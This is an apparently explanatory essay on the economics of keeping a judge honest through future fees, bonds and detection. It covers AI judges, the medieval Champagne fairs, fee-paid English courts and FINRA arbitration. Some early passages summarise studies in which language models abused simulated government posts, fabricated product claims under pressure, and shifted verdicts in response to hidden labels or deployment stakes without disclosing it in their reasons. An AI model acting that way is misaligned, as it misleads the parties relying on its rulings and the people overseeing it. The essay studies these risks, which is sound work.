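# Can an untrusted AI judge be kept honest by its own stake in future work?

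## When future fees outweigh a bribe

An AI judge is a software system, now usually a large language model, whose ruling decides who gets paid. Suppose a shop owner ordered a website for $5,000 and now refuses to pay, saying it does not work. The designer says it does. Their contract sends the dispute to an AI judge, which reads the files and messages, rules for one side and collects a $10 fee. The shop owner can see she is going to lose, so before the ruling comes out, she offers the judge $400 to find the site defective.

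She could make the same offer to a human arbitrator and the arithmetic would not change, so "judge" here means any person, firm or AI system whose ruling decides who gets money. If the judge is an AI system, the $400 might go to the company that runs it or to an account the system controls. An "untrusted" judge may well be honest, but nobody takes its honesty for granted. The question is whether a judge that cares only about its income would still refuse the bribe. Economists have asked much the same question about police officers, sellers and cartels since the 1970s, and they answer it by comparing the bribe with the later fees the judge would lose if the deal were discovered.

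Some evidence suggests that we shouldn't simply assume an AI system will behave well in office. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put language models into simulated government posts, such as a treasury or a parliament, and had a separate model score the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the posts, 10% of runs contained at least one failure under one set of institutions and 80% did under another. The simulations were stylised, so the difference between these rates matters more than the rates themselves. For most of the models, the rules they worked under affected the results more than the choice of model did.

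A ruling is also hard to check, because parties who could easily establish whether the website worked would hardly need a judge. They have to rely on the judge's written reasons, which are poor evidence of what influenced a language model's decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the better of two texts with invented labels. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judge models what would happen to the model whose answers they were scoring. One judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of that judge's 4,560 reasoning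 traces found no mention of any such consequence. Nobody had offered these models anything, and newer models have since replaced them. Still, reasons that leave out a date label may also leave out a bribe, so a bribed ruling would be discovered only by chance.

### The honesty condition

Suppose the judge earns w per case after running costs. If the parties stop hiring it, it earns u in the same time by doing something else. A fee one case from now is worth a little less than the same fee today, so we multiply it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If the judge keeps being hired indefinitely, its future fees are worth δw + δ²w + … = δw/(1 − δ) today. If it is dismissed, its future earnings are worth δu/(1 − δ). Its stake in future work is the difference, δ(w − u)/(1 − δ).

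Now the bribe b arrives. The judge collects today's fee whichever way it rules, so today's fee drops out of the comparison. Taking the bribe adds b for certain. With probability q somebody recognises the ruling as dishonest, and then the judge loses its stake in future work together with any bond D, meaning money that it deposited in advance and forfeits when someone finds it out. It stays honest if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

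b ≤ q [ D + δ(w − u)/(1 − δ) ]

If selling one ruling is unprofitable for a judge, so is selling every ruling at the same price until somebody notices. Comparing the value of that plan with a lifetime of honest fees gives the same inequality as for a single sale.

If a judge earns a net fee of $10 per case, has no other work to fall back on, has posted no bond and has a discount factor of 0.99, its future fees are worth $990 today, or 99 times the fee. If a dishonest ruling has an even chance of being discovered, the judge expects to lose half of that by taking a bribe, so it refuses anything up to $495. It would turn down the shop owner's $400 but accept $500, which she can afford to offer with $5,000 in dispute.

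The discount factor covers more than impatience. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a paper on repeated games, treats it simply as the probability that the game continues, and that reading may be the one that matters for an AI judge. Suppose that after each case the operator has a 5% chance of replacing the judge with a newer model, however well the judge has ruled. The next case then counts for 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 as much as this one, the value of future work falls from 99 fees to about 16, and the limit drops from $495 to about $79. The $400 bribe is now more than enough. If the judge knows a case is its last, it has no future fees to lose, so the limit is zero. It would have something to forfeit only if it had posted a bond that outlasts the case or was due to be paid afterward.

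A 5% risk per case is a harsh assumption for a busy judge. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper on sellers, Shapiro (1980) points out that the relevant interest rate is the rate per transaction, so frequent trade lowers the premium needed to keep them honest. At 5% interest a year, a $10 judge that hears one case a year refuses bribes up to $100, while one that hears a thousand refuses bribes up to about $100,000. This is the strongest point in the arithmetic in favor of AI judges, which can hear far more cases than any human. But replacing the model removes most of the advantage. If the operator does so once in every thousand cases on average, the busy judge's limit falls to about $4,760.

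### Late, mistaken and fading detection

The even chance of detection leaves out, among other things, the time detection takes. The parties may need a long run of cases to tell a corrupt judge from an unlucky one. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyzes repeated games in which players can detect cheating only by statistical testing. Its condition for how patient players must be includes the discount factor raised to the power of the delay. If dismissal comes 50 cases later, the $495 limit falls to about $299. With the 5% replacement risk as well, it falls below $4, because the judge will probably have been replaced before the corruption is detected. Neither figure includes the further bribes the judge could collect in the meantime.

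Then there are false alarms. Somebody loses every dispute, and losers complain. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, allow for a record that sometimes marks an honest act as a betrayal. If f is the chance that an honest ruling costs the judge its position, and there is no bond or outside work, their limit becomes

b ≤ δ(q − f)w / (1 − δ(1 − f))

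With f at 5% and everything else as before, the limit is about $75, slightly worse than under the same risk of replacement. Honest judges lose their jobs as often as they would under replacement, and the difference in how honest and dishonest judges are treated also shrinks. Dismissing judges more readily can therefore weaken their incentive to stay honest.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. In their simulated marketplace, language models write product listings, and the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and never learns which claims are true. Their rule penalises only complaints above the rate that an honest seller would attract. It also penalises highly rated sellers more per complaint, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less. With the values they chose, a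 buyer misled by a seller at the top of the rating scale complains less than a quarter as often as one misled by a seller at the bottom. If a judge's detection probability fell in the same proportion, from 0.5 to about 0.11, its limit would fall from $495 to roughly $108. Nobody has measured this drop in scrutiny, which is an input to the model, but it seems plausible because people stop checking those they have come to trust.

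The same experiments offer evidence on whether AI systems respond to this kind of stake at all. The models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure, even when told to be honest. They fabricated much less once lying reduced their sales, provided that the system prompted them to reconsider their behaviour whenever their score fell. Merely stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. The honesty condition describes a judge that works out what it stands to lose, so a judge that never connects taking a bribe today with having no cases next month will not be deterred, however large the stake.

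### The fee that honesty requires

Turned round, the condition gives the fee that parties have to pay if they want an honest ruling:

w − u ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × (b/q − D)

To withstand a bribe of $1 million, with the same discount factor and detection probability and no bond, the judge needs about $20,200 per case. It needs this in every case it expects to hear, including those in which nobody would try to bribe it. With the 5% risk of replacement included, it needs about $126,500 per case.

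Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found the same thing for sellers of goods whose quality buyers discover only after paying. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promise, but that all buyers hear of a deception at once and never again buy anything from that seller that they cannot inspect first. Even this threat does not deter cheating in a competitive market, because the price falls to the cost of production and the seller has no future profit to lose. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". They quote Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because they were entrusted with precious metals.

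This is a problem for AI judges because running a model is cheap. If rival operators undercut each other until the fee just covers the computing bill, then w is zero and so is the largest bribe the judge will refuse. Klein and Leffler argue that informed buyers would avoid a seller whose price is too low to keep it honest. The parties would then have to know roughly what a ruling costs to produce and deliberately choose the more expensive judge. Klein and Leffler's result also requires that a cheating seller be unable to expand its sales too much before anyone notices. At an interest rate of 5%, output must not grow by more than twenty times. A factory meets this condition more easily than software does, and an AI judge that could take on a hundred times its usual caseload for a single afternoon of corrupt rulings might fail it.

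Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also models high-quality goods as selling above cost, and treats the premium as a return on what the seller spent to build its reputation. In the working-paper version, the premium equals the interest rate per period times the saving from cheating. If buyers don't always notice poor quality, Shapiro divides the interest rate by the probability that they do. A discount factor of 0.99 is an interest rate of about 1.01% per case. With a 0.5 chance of being noticed and $1 million to gain from cheating, the premium is again about $20,200.

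The judge does not necessarily have to get rich, because a dollar of bond counts as much as a dollar of future fees in the inequality. In the example, a $2 million bond would replace the whole premium. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying law enforcers enough to deter bribery and recovering the cost through a fee on entering the job. Klein and Leffler's sellers reach a similar position by spending money on signs, logos and carpets cut to fit one store, all of which lose their value if the customers leave.

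*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) relies on the bond to keep auditors honest when they vet add-on "skills" for language-model agents. Auditors who vote against the final verdict forfeit a deposit larger than the bribe. But the analysis assumes that the 19 other auditors on a panel vote truthfully, so a bribed vote is always detected. The detection probability q in the honesty condition is then 1, and a bond just above the bribe is enough. If the chance of detection were one half, the bond would have to be twice the bribe. Even that chance may be optimistic for a lone judge, whose verdict can't be compared with other votes.

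### The folk theorem and the last case

The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) credits the most relevant version to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986, and states roughly that if players care enough about the future, they can sustain any combination of actions that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. Repeating those actions for ever is then the outcome of an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Honest rulings in return for steady work can be such an outcome.

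The survey *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) concludes that for sufficiently patient players, even a small loss in every future round outweighs any finite gain today. This is true, but a particular judge may not be patient enough. A judge that earns $10 a case would need a discount factor of about 0.999995 to turn down a $1 million bribe. Even if it were otherwise perfectly patient, its chance of losing the job for unrelated reasons would have to stay below one in 200,000 per case.

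The theorem also shows only what can happen, and *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* stresses that it doesn't guarantee players will reach any particular equilibrium. The model of Aperjis and colleagues always has another equilibrium, one without trust. A judge that expects no further work has no reason to rule honestly, and parties who expect dishonest rulings have no reason to send it work, so neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone.

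The honesty condition assumes that the parties will dismiss a judge after a proven bribe, but they may choose to keep it. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes clients who keep using a provider that sometimes cheats them, because the alternatives are no better and complaining is a burden. If the parties would likewise keep using a bribed judge, q is close to zero even if every sold ruling becomes public.

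A known end date can also undermine the judge's stake in future fees. Suppose everyone knows that the judge will retire after case 100. In case 100 it has no later fees to lose, so it sells the ruling. The parties can foresee this, so nobody with a case worth bribing over brings it as case 100. Case 99 is then in effect the last one, and the judge sells that ruling instead. The same reasoning runs back to case 1. Klein and Leffler describe the same result for a firm with a known final period, where no premium, however high, can secure quality in any period. The formal version in the wireless survey covers games that have a single equilibrium when played once. If such a game is repeated a fixed number of times, the only credible solution is to play that equilibrium in every round.

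The collapse depends on the parties ceasing to send cases. If they keep sending cases and paying fees regardless, the judge's limit falls gradually instead. The $10 judge's limit is about $86 with 19 cases still to come after the present one, $47 with ten to come, and zero in the last case. The judge that faces a 5% chance of replacement after each case can also expect 19 more cases on average, but it never knows which will be the last, and its limit stays at $79 throughout. Klein and Leffler make the same point about firms. If buyers know that a firm will not last forever but don't know when it will end, a premium may still deter cheating, though some buyers will be cheated in a period that turns out to be the last. An operator that wants honest rulings up to the end therefore has a reason not to announce the retirement date, at least if it can also keep the date from the judge.

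### Bribes of different sizes

So far the bribe has been a fixed sum. In practice, most disputes are small and a few are enormous, so the bribe can be much larger in some cases than in others, while the judge's stake in future work stays about the same. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studies a similar mismatch in cartels, where firms keep prices high by threatening a price war against any member that undercuts the rest. When demand is high this year, the gain from undercutting grows but the threatened loss does not, because it depends on average future profits. In the 1984 working paper, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, the full monopoly price would tempt every member to cheat once demand rises above a certain level. The cartel survives such a boom by lowering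 its own price, which reduces the gain from cheating until it is no longer profitable.

They found support in the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on US manufacturing data, found less support. It found little sign of price wars in booms or in recessions, although margins in the high-margin industries did fall in booms and rise in recessions, as the model predicts. The logic of the cutoff is still useful for a judge, because it holds whether or not firms behave this way.

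A judge that faces bribes of varying size takes only those above its limit. Aperjis and colleagues model this situation, and mention the worry that an eBay seller might be trustworthy in general but dishonest on the rare very expensive item. eBay's summary score counted good and bad ratings without showing the prices of the items that received bad ones. A judge's record that only counts rulings has the same flaw, because it doesn't distinguish an honest ruling with $50 at stake from one with $1 million at stake.

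Their equations also imply that a judge may refuse small bribes because it is waiting for a large one. Suppose that the $10 judge is offered no more than $400 in ordinary cases, but $100,000 in one case out of a thousand. Its position is now worth more than its fees, because keeping the position also preserves its chance of getting the large bribe. With the earlier discount factor and detection probability, the bribe needed to corrupt it in an ordinary case rises from $495 to about $5,200. Such a judge would be expected to give hundreds of honest rulings, so those rulings are weak evidence of how it will rule when offered $100,000.

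Raising fees is a clumsy way to deter bribery, because the judge weighs the average fee from future cases against a bribe that could be as large as the sum at stake today. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an even chance of detection, the average fee has to be about 2% of the largest bribe the judge will ever face. If all disputes are of similar size, a 2% charge is enough. But if the largest is fifty times the average, the required fee equals the whole sum in dispute in an average case, which nobody would pay.

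Capping the value of a case limits the bribe a judge is likely to be offered. A losing party will not normally pay more for a ruling than the ruling is worth to it, so a judge that refuses bribes up to $495 can safely hear disputes up to $495. By that standard, the dispute over the $5,000 website was too large for a judge with a $10 fee, but a judge that regularly nets about $101 a case could take it. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel similarly reduces the gain from cheating during a boom. Jurca and Faltings cite a related result by Braynov and Sandholm, in which traders scale the amount they exchange to how trustworthy the other side is, and the market does as well as one in which everybody is trustworthy. That result rests on assumptions about costs and prices that Jurca and Faltings consider uncommon in electronic markets. A cap also leaves larger disputes without a judge unless one can be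 found elsewhere.

Whoever sets the cap must also define carefully what counts as one case. If 3,000 contracts of $400 each pay out on the same fact, a single false finding moves $1.2 million, even though no contract comes near the limit. A judge that can bet on its own ruling can also profit from a false one without being bribed. Its one-time gain then depends on how much money other people will bet against it, which a cap on the size of the dispute does not limit.

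## The private judge of the Champagne fairs

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants traded at the Champagne fairs, a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns east of Paris. Flemish and French traders came to sell cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals to sell spices and luxuries. Many of their deals were promises to deliver or pay later, and a merchant who broke a promise could go home and never come back. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, set their model at the fairs. In it, merchants obey a judge's rulings even though he cannot seize goods or imprison anyone. They also examine what happens if the judge, who lives on fees, is corrupt, and in their analysis his future fees matter much less than one would expect.

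### Strangers who trade once

In the model, traders meet in pairs, and each can deal honestly or cheat. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A cheat who meets an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything, as if they had not traded. In a single deal, each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat.

Repeated dealing between the same two people could solve this, but Milgrom and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. If everyone knows who cheated last time, the next merchant to meet the cheat can punish the cheating, and patient traders stay honest. Long-distance merchants lacked that knowledge. In the main model, no two traders meet twice, and no future partner hears what a trader has done. Cheating then has no later consequences, so everyone cheats at every opportunity.

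The judge keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader can pay Q to ask whether the partner is on it. If the partner then cheats, a trader who asked can complain, at a cost of C, and the judge (at this stage honest and never mistaken) awards damages J. The cheater doesn't have to pay, but an unpaid judgment goes on the list, and everyone who later asks about that trader will refuse to deal. Traders pay to ask because only those who asked can complain, so a partner can safely cheat anyone who didn't. These fees also give the judge a steady income even if no dispute ever arises.

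Honest trade holds up if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

Here δ is the traders' discount factor, not the judge's, and f(J) is what it costs a cheat to pay J, including any value lost in the transfer. (A merchant whose wealth is mostly land can't easily turn it into cash at a fair.) The left side is everything an honest trader expects to earn from the next deal onwards, after paying for queries. If the judgment cost more than that, the cheat would give up the fairs instead of paying. The judgment must also be large enough to cancel the α − 1 that cheating adds to an honest profit, and to make complaining worth the victim's trouble.

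This condition isn't very hard to satisfy. A discount factor of 0.90 is enough even in the most demanding of their numerical examples, where cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, each query costs a third of an honest profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transit. Almendares (2025), in the reappraisal *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses how little the traders need to know. They see only whether a partner has an outstanding judgment, never the partner's full history.

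### A judge who makes threats

Milgrom and colleagues then allow the judge to be dishonest in one way, by demanding bribes. He earns a fee of ε out of the Q that each trader pays to ask. Before the traders ask, he can demand a bribe B from one who owes nothing. If the trader refuses to pay but asks anyway, the judge will falsely report an unpaid judgment against him and the deal will fall through. They assume that the judge always carries out this threat. Otherwise the problem would be easy to solve, because there is an equilibrium in which traders refuse to pay the bribe and the judge backs down.

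The victim has no way to warn anybody. There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which the judge never demands a bribe, and it rests on what traders expect to happen after they pay. Anyone who has paid once expects him to come back in every later round and demand α − Q, which is the most that even a cheat could make in that round. With no future profit left to protect, traders who pay have no reason to stay honest either, so they cheat today's partner and ignore the judgment. Paying is therefore worth α − Q − B today and nothing afterwards. Refusing means missing today's deal, for a profit of zero, and then trading normally from the next round on for 1 − Q a time. Traders refuse even the smallest demand if

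α ≤ Q + δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ)

This is the extra condition in their Theorem 4, with the terms rearranged. They don't apply it to their own numerical examples, and all three fail it:

| Profit from cheating (α) | Cost of a query (Q) | Discount factor that is enough with an honest judge | Discount factor needed if the judge can extort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
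| 7 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At a discount factor of 0.67, for instance, traders in the first example would refuse every demand only if cheating earned 1.5 or less, and it earns 2. If δ is the chance of another round, a trader can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. The examples need two, four and nine expected further rounds with an honest judge, and three, five and ten with a judge who can extort. The last two columns differ by this extra round, which makes up for the round of honest profit a trader loses by refusing a demand. At the lower discount factors, traders would pay any demand smaller than 1 − Q, the whole net profit on an honest deal, and each of them would then cheat somebody.

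The judge's stake in future work does not restrain him here. If he makes a demand, the trader refuses and stays away for one round, then returns and pays the usual fee, so the judge loses only ε. The judge's own discount factor does not appear in the condition, so a judge who cared nothing for the future would behave as well as a patient one. Paying him more doesn't help either, and raising Q to do so makes things worse, because traders then have less future profit to protect by refusing. In the first example, raising Q from 0.50 to 0.75 raises the discount factor traders need from 0.75 to 0.83. Under the honesty condition, by contrast, higher fees make a judge harder to bribe.

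A judge who sets his own prices might well raise Q in this way. In *On Modes of Economic Governance*, Dixit (2003) studies private intermediaries who sell traders information and enforcement for profit. He finds that they can improve on having no enforcement but fall short of the best outcome for society.

Theorem 4 depends on traders expecting the worst of a judge once they have paid him a bribe. If they expected him to demand no more than a modest, customary bribe, patient traders would pay it every time and refuse anything larger, and that would also be an equilibrium. Traders must also expect to meet the judge again. If a trader knows that the judge will leave after this round and that his successor won't know who paid, the trader does better to hand over part of the day's profit than to lose all of it.

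### Selling silence to the guilty

The trader in Theorem 4 has done nothing wrong and pays the bribe only to be left alone. A trader who does have an unpaid judgment could also bribe the judge, in this case to hide it. This trader earns nothing if the judge reports the truth. But if the judge reports a clean record, the trader can cheat the next partner, ignore the new judgment as well, and gain α − Q, part of which can go to the judge. Milgrom and colleagues raise this case at the end of their discussion of corruption. They think it is probably the most difficult one, and they leave it unsolved.

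I would be surprised if any judge found it easier, whatever the century.

This kind of bribe is harder to deter because nobody present has a reason to refuse it. Theorem 4 relies on a client who would rather miss a deal than pay, but this client came to pay. The bribe harms the client's next partner, who isn't there. The shop owner's $400 was the same kind of bribe, because she and the judge would both gain and the designer would probably never hear of it. Without a reluctant client, the judge's own stake in future work has to deter the bribe after all.

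In the most demanding example, the guilty trader could offer a bribe of up to 6.67, while the two queries on a deal bring the judge at most 0.67. If he keeps all of that as profit and has a discount factor of 0.99 from one deal to the next, his future fees are worth 66. By the honesty condition, he then refuses the bribe as long as the chance of discovery is above about 10%. However, it is hard to see how the chance could reach even 10%. The cheated partner knows that a trader with a clean record cheated, which is also what a first offence looks like. The earlier victim knows about the old judgment but never meets the later victim, so only the judge knows both facts.

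Almendares describes the equilibrium as robust to "some degree of corruption" by the judge. That is a fair description for extortion, but not for bribes from the guilty. Almendares also argues in the same review that a complete public record of transactions, such as a blockchain (a shared ledger that users can inspect), provides far more information than honest trade requires. But if the judge might take bribes to conceal judgments, a public list of them could be worth the trouble of keeping, because he can't hide an entry that everybody can read. He could still take a bribe for the ruling itself, before there is a judgment to list.

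Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, shows that reputation can deter a bribe from which both sides gain, provided that discovery is certain. A certifier tests products for a price p, at a cost of c per test, but it can also offer a maker a perfect grade in return for a bribe, without testing the product at all. Buyers learn the true quality once they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust the certifier again. Quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Products without a certificate sell for p in equilibrium, so no maker will pay more than 1 − p for a false perfect grade. Rearranged, the condition for honesty is

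λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c)/(1 − δ)

where 1 − 2p is the share of makers who buy an honest certificate and λ is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier. This is the honesty condition with a detection probability of 1 and no bond. If testing is free and bribes arrive in full, a certifier that charges the most profitable price, 0.25, needs a discount factor of about 0.86. Strausz also finds that a single certifier can stay honest at a lower price than several who divide the market, since it has more future business to lose. None of this would help at the fairs of the model, where merchants find out that a partner cheated but not that the judge lied.

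Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, find that paying enforcement agents for each violation they report reduces bribery by the guilty but encourages agents to frame the innocent. Paying the judge a bonus for each unpaid judgment he reported would likewise increase the bribe needed to keep him silent, but it would also make false reports more profitable.

### Who judged at the fairs

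Milgrom and colleagues present their model as a simplified account of real history, in which medieval merchants developed their own commercial law, the "law merchant", and their own judges applied it without a state to enforce the rulings. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and concluded that "there were no private judges". By the 1170s the counts of Champagne were appointing officials called fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Losers could appeal to the count's high court and, after Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, to the Parlement of Paris. The city of Milan appealed to the Parlement in 1296 against a ban the wardens had imposed. Town and church courts also heard merchants' disputes.

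In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens (2015) likewise argues that merchants had little need for a separate law because local governments protected their rights. The wardens were not necessarily merchants, and Kadens suggests that active traders would not have wanted to spend their time at a fair judging cases and risk alienating customers. According to Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, historians consider the case against the existence of a universal law made and run by merchants conclusive.

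The 1990 article makes more careful claims than much of the work built on it. It says the judge might be a local official, whom the local lord could appoint. It also acknowledges that merchants at the fairs didn't have to make queries, because the fairs controlled entry and kept out anyone with an unpaid judgment. The mathematical model would work equally well with a public judge, but it assumes that nobody can force a cheat to pay, which the courts in Champagne often could do.

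However, they could do so only while the debtor was in Champagne. After about 1260 the wardens could threaten to ban all the merchants of a town whose courts failed to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of such bans before then, and neither concerned an ordinary commercial debt. They suggest that for the fairs' first eighty years as Europe's leading market, debtors who had gone home paid because they would otherwise have had to stay away for good and lose the profits of trading there. The same threat makes cheats pay in the model, though the model has a private judge where the fairs had public courts. But if the historians are right, the fairs are no evidence that a judge who lives on fees and answers to nobody will stay honest, because the wardens answered to a prince and merchants could often take a case to another court.

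The prince had a stake of his own, because the fairs brought him a large income. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to the fair at Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation for them and wrote that such an injury tended to "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The French crown inherited this income in 1285, but in 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, it confiscated the goods, credits and buildings of Flemish merchants at the fairs. The town of Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres. Taxes from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 livres in 1298–9, partly because the war itself kept merchants away. If the crown gained as much as Ypres lost, the missing taxes would have taken about five years to cancel the gain, and Ypres was only one of the Flemish towns. A king who needed money for a war might have accepted that exchange.

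The Italians' experience was closer to Theorem 4. In 1291 the crown arrested Italian merchants and let them resume trading only after they agreed to pay large sums. It made them pay again in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. Traders in the model refuse the first demand because they expect a series like this one. But they risk only a missed deal by refusing, while the Italians were under arrest. In 1295 Lombard merchants offered the count of Flanders money for permission to set up in Ghent instead. The last important group of Italians left the fairs in 1350.

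## Arbitrators and courts that depend on the parties for cases

In the model of the Champagne fairs, both traders pay the judge, and each wants the truth about the other. Many real tribunals get their cases from one side only, as when a plaintiff picks the court or a bank names the arbitrator in the small print of a credit card agreement. A judge who wants more work then has a reason to please the party that sends it, and that party would usually rather win than get an accurate ruling.

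Suppose a bank sends all its disputes to one judge, and drops the judge with probability r after any ruling in a customer's favour. With probability q, an outside authority recognises a ruling that wrongly favours the bank, bars the judge and confiscates its bond D. If the judge's stake in future work is V and it cares only about income, it will rule for a customer who deserves to win only if

rV ≤ q(V + D)

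Without a bond, V cancels out, so raising the fee doesn't affect whether the judge is honest. The judge is honest only if the authority is at least as likely to catch a false ruling as the bank is to punish a true one. A bond can help, but it has to grow in proportion to the stake, so a better-paid judge needs a bigger one. If r is 10%, q is 2% and the stake is $990, as it was for the $10 judge, the bond has to be at least $3,960. The judge can have a reason to rule falsely for the bank even if nobody offers it a bribe or tells it what the bank wants.

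### Courts that plaintiffs could choose

English judges once earned part of their income from litigants who could choose between courts. Klerman (2007) studied King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer, the three main courts of the common law, which judges developed largely through their own decisions. By 1600 a plaintiff could take almost any dispute over property, contract or injury to whichever of the three he liked. Litigants paid fees at every stage, and some of these fees went to the judges. In 1797 fees made up 37% of the official income of the chief justice of King's Bench and 19% of the income of the court's other judges.

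Klerman hypothesises that competition for these fees tilted the law towards plaintiffs. In his model, two courts each choose a legal rule, and plaintiffs go to the court whose rule favours them more. A court slightly more generous than its rival takes every case, so the courts outdo each other until both have the most pro-plaintiff rule possible and share the cases again. A generous rule might also reduce litigation, because people take more care not to be sued. But this stops the courts from outdoing each other only if one small step towards plaintiffs cuts the number of cases by half or more. If the drop is smaller, a court still gets more cases by taking all that remain than by sharing the original number equally.

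A court that favours plaintiffs to attract cases needs them to notice, unlike a bribed judge, who hides the favour. Contract law favoured plaintiffs in ways they could easily see. For example, a debtor who repaid a loan but forgot to get a written receipt or have the bond cancelled had no defence if the creditor sued for the money again. He could, however, ask Chancery, a separate royal court, to order the creditor to stop. Chancery also charged fees, but in these cases debtors brought it the work, and it was Chancery that developed many of the contract defences lawyers know today.

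In 1799 Parliament in effect put all the Exchequer judges on fixed pay, along with all the judges of the other two courts except their chief justices. It did the same for those two chief justices in 1825. Klerman argues that lawmakers were unhappy with the fee system in general and were not trying to correct a bias, so a change in rulings after 1799 would point to the fees as the cause. He collected the leading contract and injury cases that three modern legal scholars discuss. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 cases from 1600 to 1798 but only 57% of the 203 from 1800 to 1872. Chance alone would not easily explain a drop that large.

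Klerman's other results are weaker. Among all reported cases in King's Bench and Common Pleas, plaintiffs won 55% in 1798 and 50% in 1800, a difference that could be chance. Klerman thinks settlements blur this comparison, because parties who can foresee the outcome don't go to trial. The 1825 change had no visible effect, perhaps because a chief justice was only one of four judges deciding each case. A bigger problem for his explanation is that plaintiffs' win rate in the leading cases had already fallen to 54% in 1775–98, while the judges were still collecting fees. Klerman attributes this largely to nine King's Bench decisions from the early 1790s, all cited by the same historian. He may be right, but he came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and another cause remains possible.

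Judges who are paid salaries may still compete for cases. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly argue that some modern American judges want more cases, for prestige, local benefits or re-election, and so favour plaintiffs, because plaintiffs choose the court. According to a review of their article on the legal site Jotwell, local rules and practices helped one federal district in eastern Texas attract about 28% of the country's patent suits at the time.

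### Striking names from a random list

One possible remedy is to give both parties a say. In the United States, nearly all brokerage contracts send disputes to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) examined 4,699 of these disputes between customers and financial advisers, decided between 1998 and 2019. The median customer claimed $240,000.

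Under the rules in force for much of that period, a computer drew ten names at random from FINRA's roster. The customer and the firm could each strike up to four names, and then each ranked the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case. Larger cases had three arbitrators, each from a separate list. Arbitrators earned $300 a hearing and nothing for being on the roster.

An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim. In 536 cases for which Egan and colleagues had the full lists, arbitrators whose awards were below average had about a 50% better chance of selection than those whose awards were above it. Differences between cases can't easily explain this, because the comparison is between people on the same list for the same case. If both sides knew the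 arbitrators equally well, each would strike the other's favourites, and leaning towards the industry would not bring an arbitrator more work.

The most likely explanation is that firms know which arbitrators to strike from the list. Firms arbitrate often, and some reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to avoid, while most customers arbitrate once in their lives. Customers who hired specialist lawyers got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard customers representing themselves.

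Comparing arbitrators with one another cannot show whether they all lean the same way. To estimate a shared lean, Egan and colleagues built a model in which each arbitrator has a view of the fair award but can rule lower to get more work, at some strain on their conscience. They estimated the size of that strain from a 2007 rule change, when FINRA limited the number of strikes. Annoying a firm became less risky for arbitrators, and awards rose by about 5 points. By their estimate, an arbitrator will set an award one point below what seems fair for an extra $100 of income.

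In the model, the average customer receives 53% of the sum claimed, but would receive 61% if neither side had a say in who heard the case. The difference is worth about $60,000 on an average claim. Roughly 60% of it comes from firms' skill at striking names, and the other 40% from arbitrators lowering their awards to avoid being struck. Those lower awards hurt even a customer with an excellent lawyer, because the arbitrators have adapted to other customers.

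| Change to the selection system | Estimated change in the average award, in points of the sum claimed |
|---|---|
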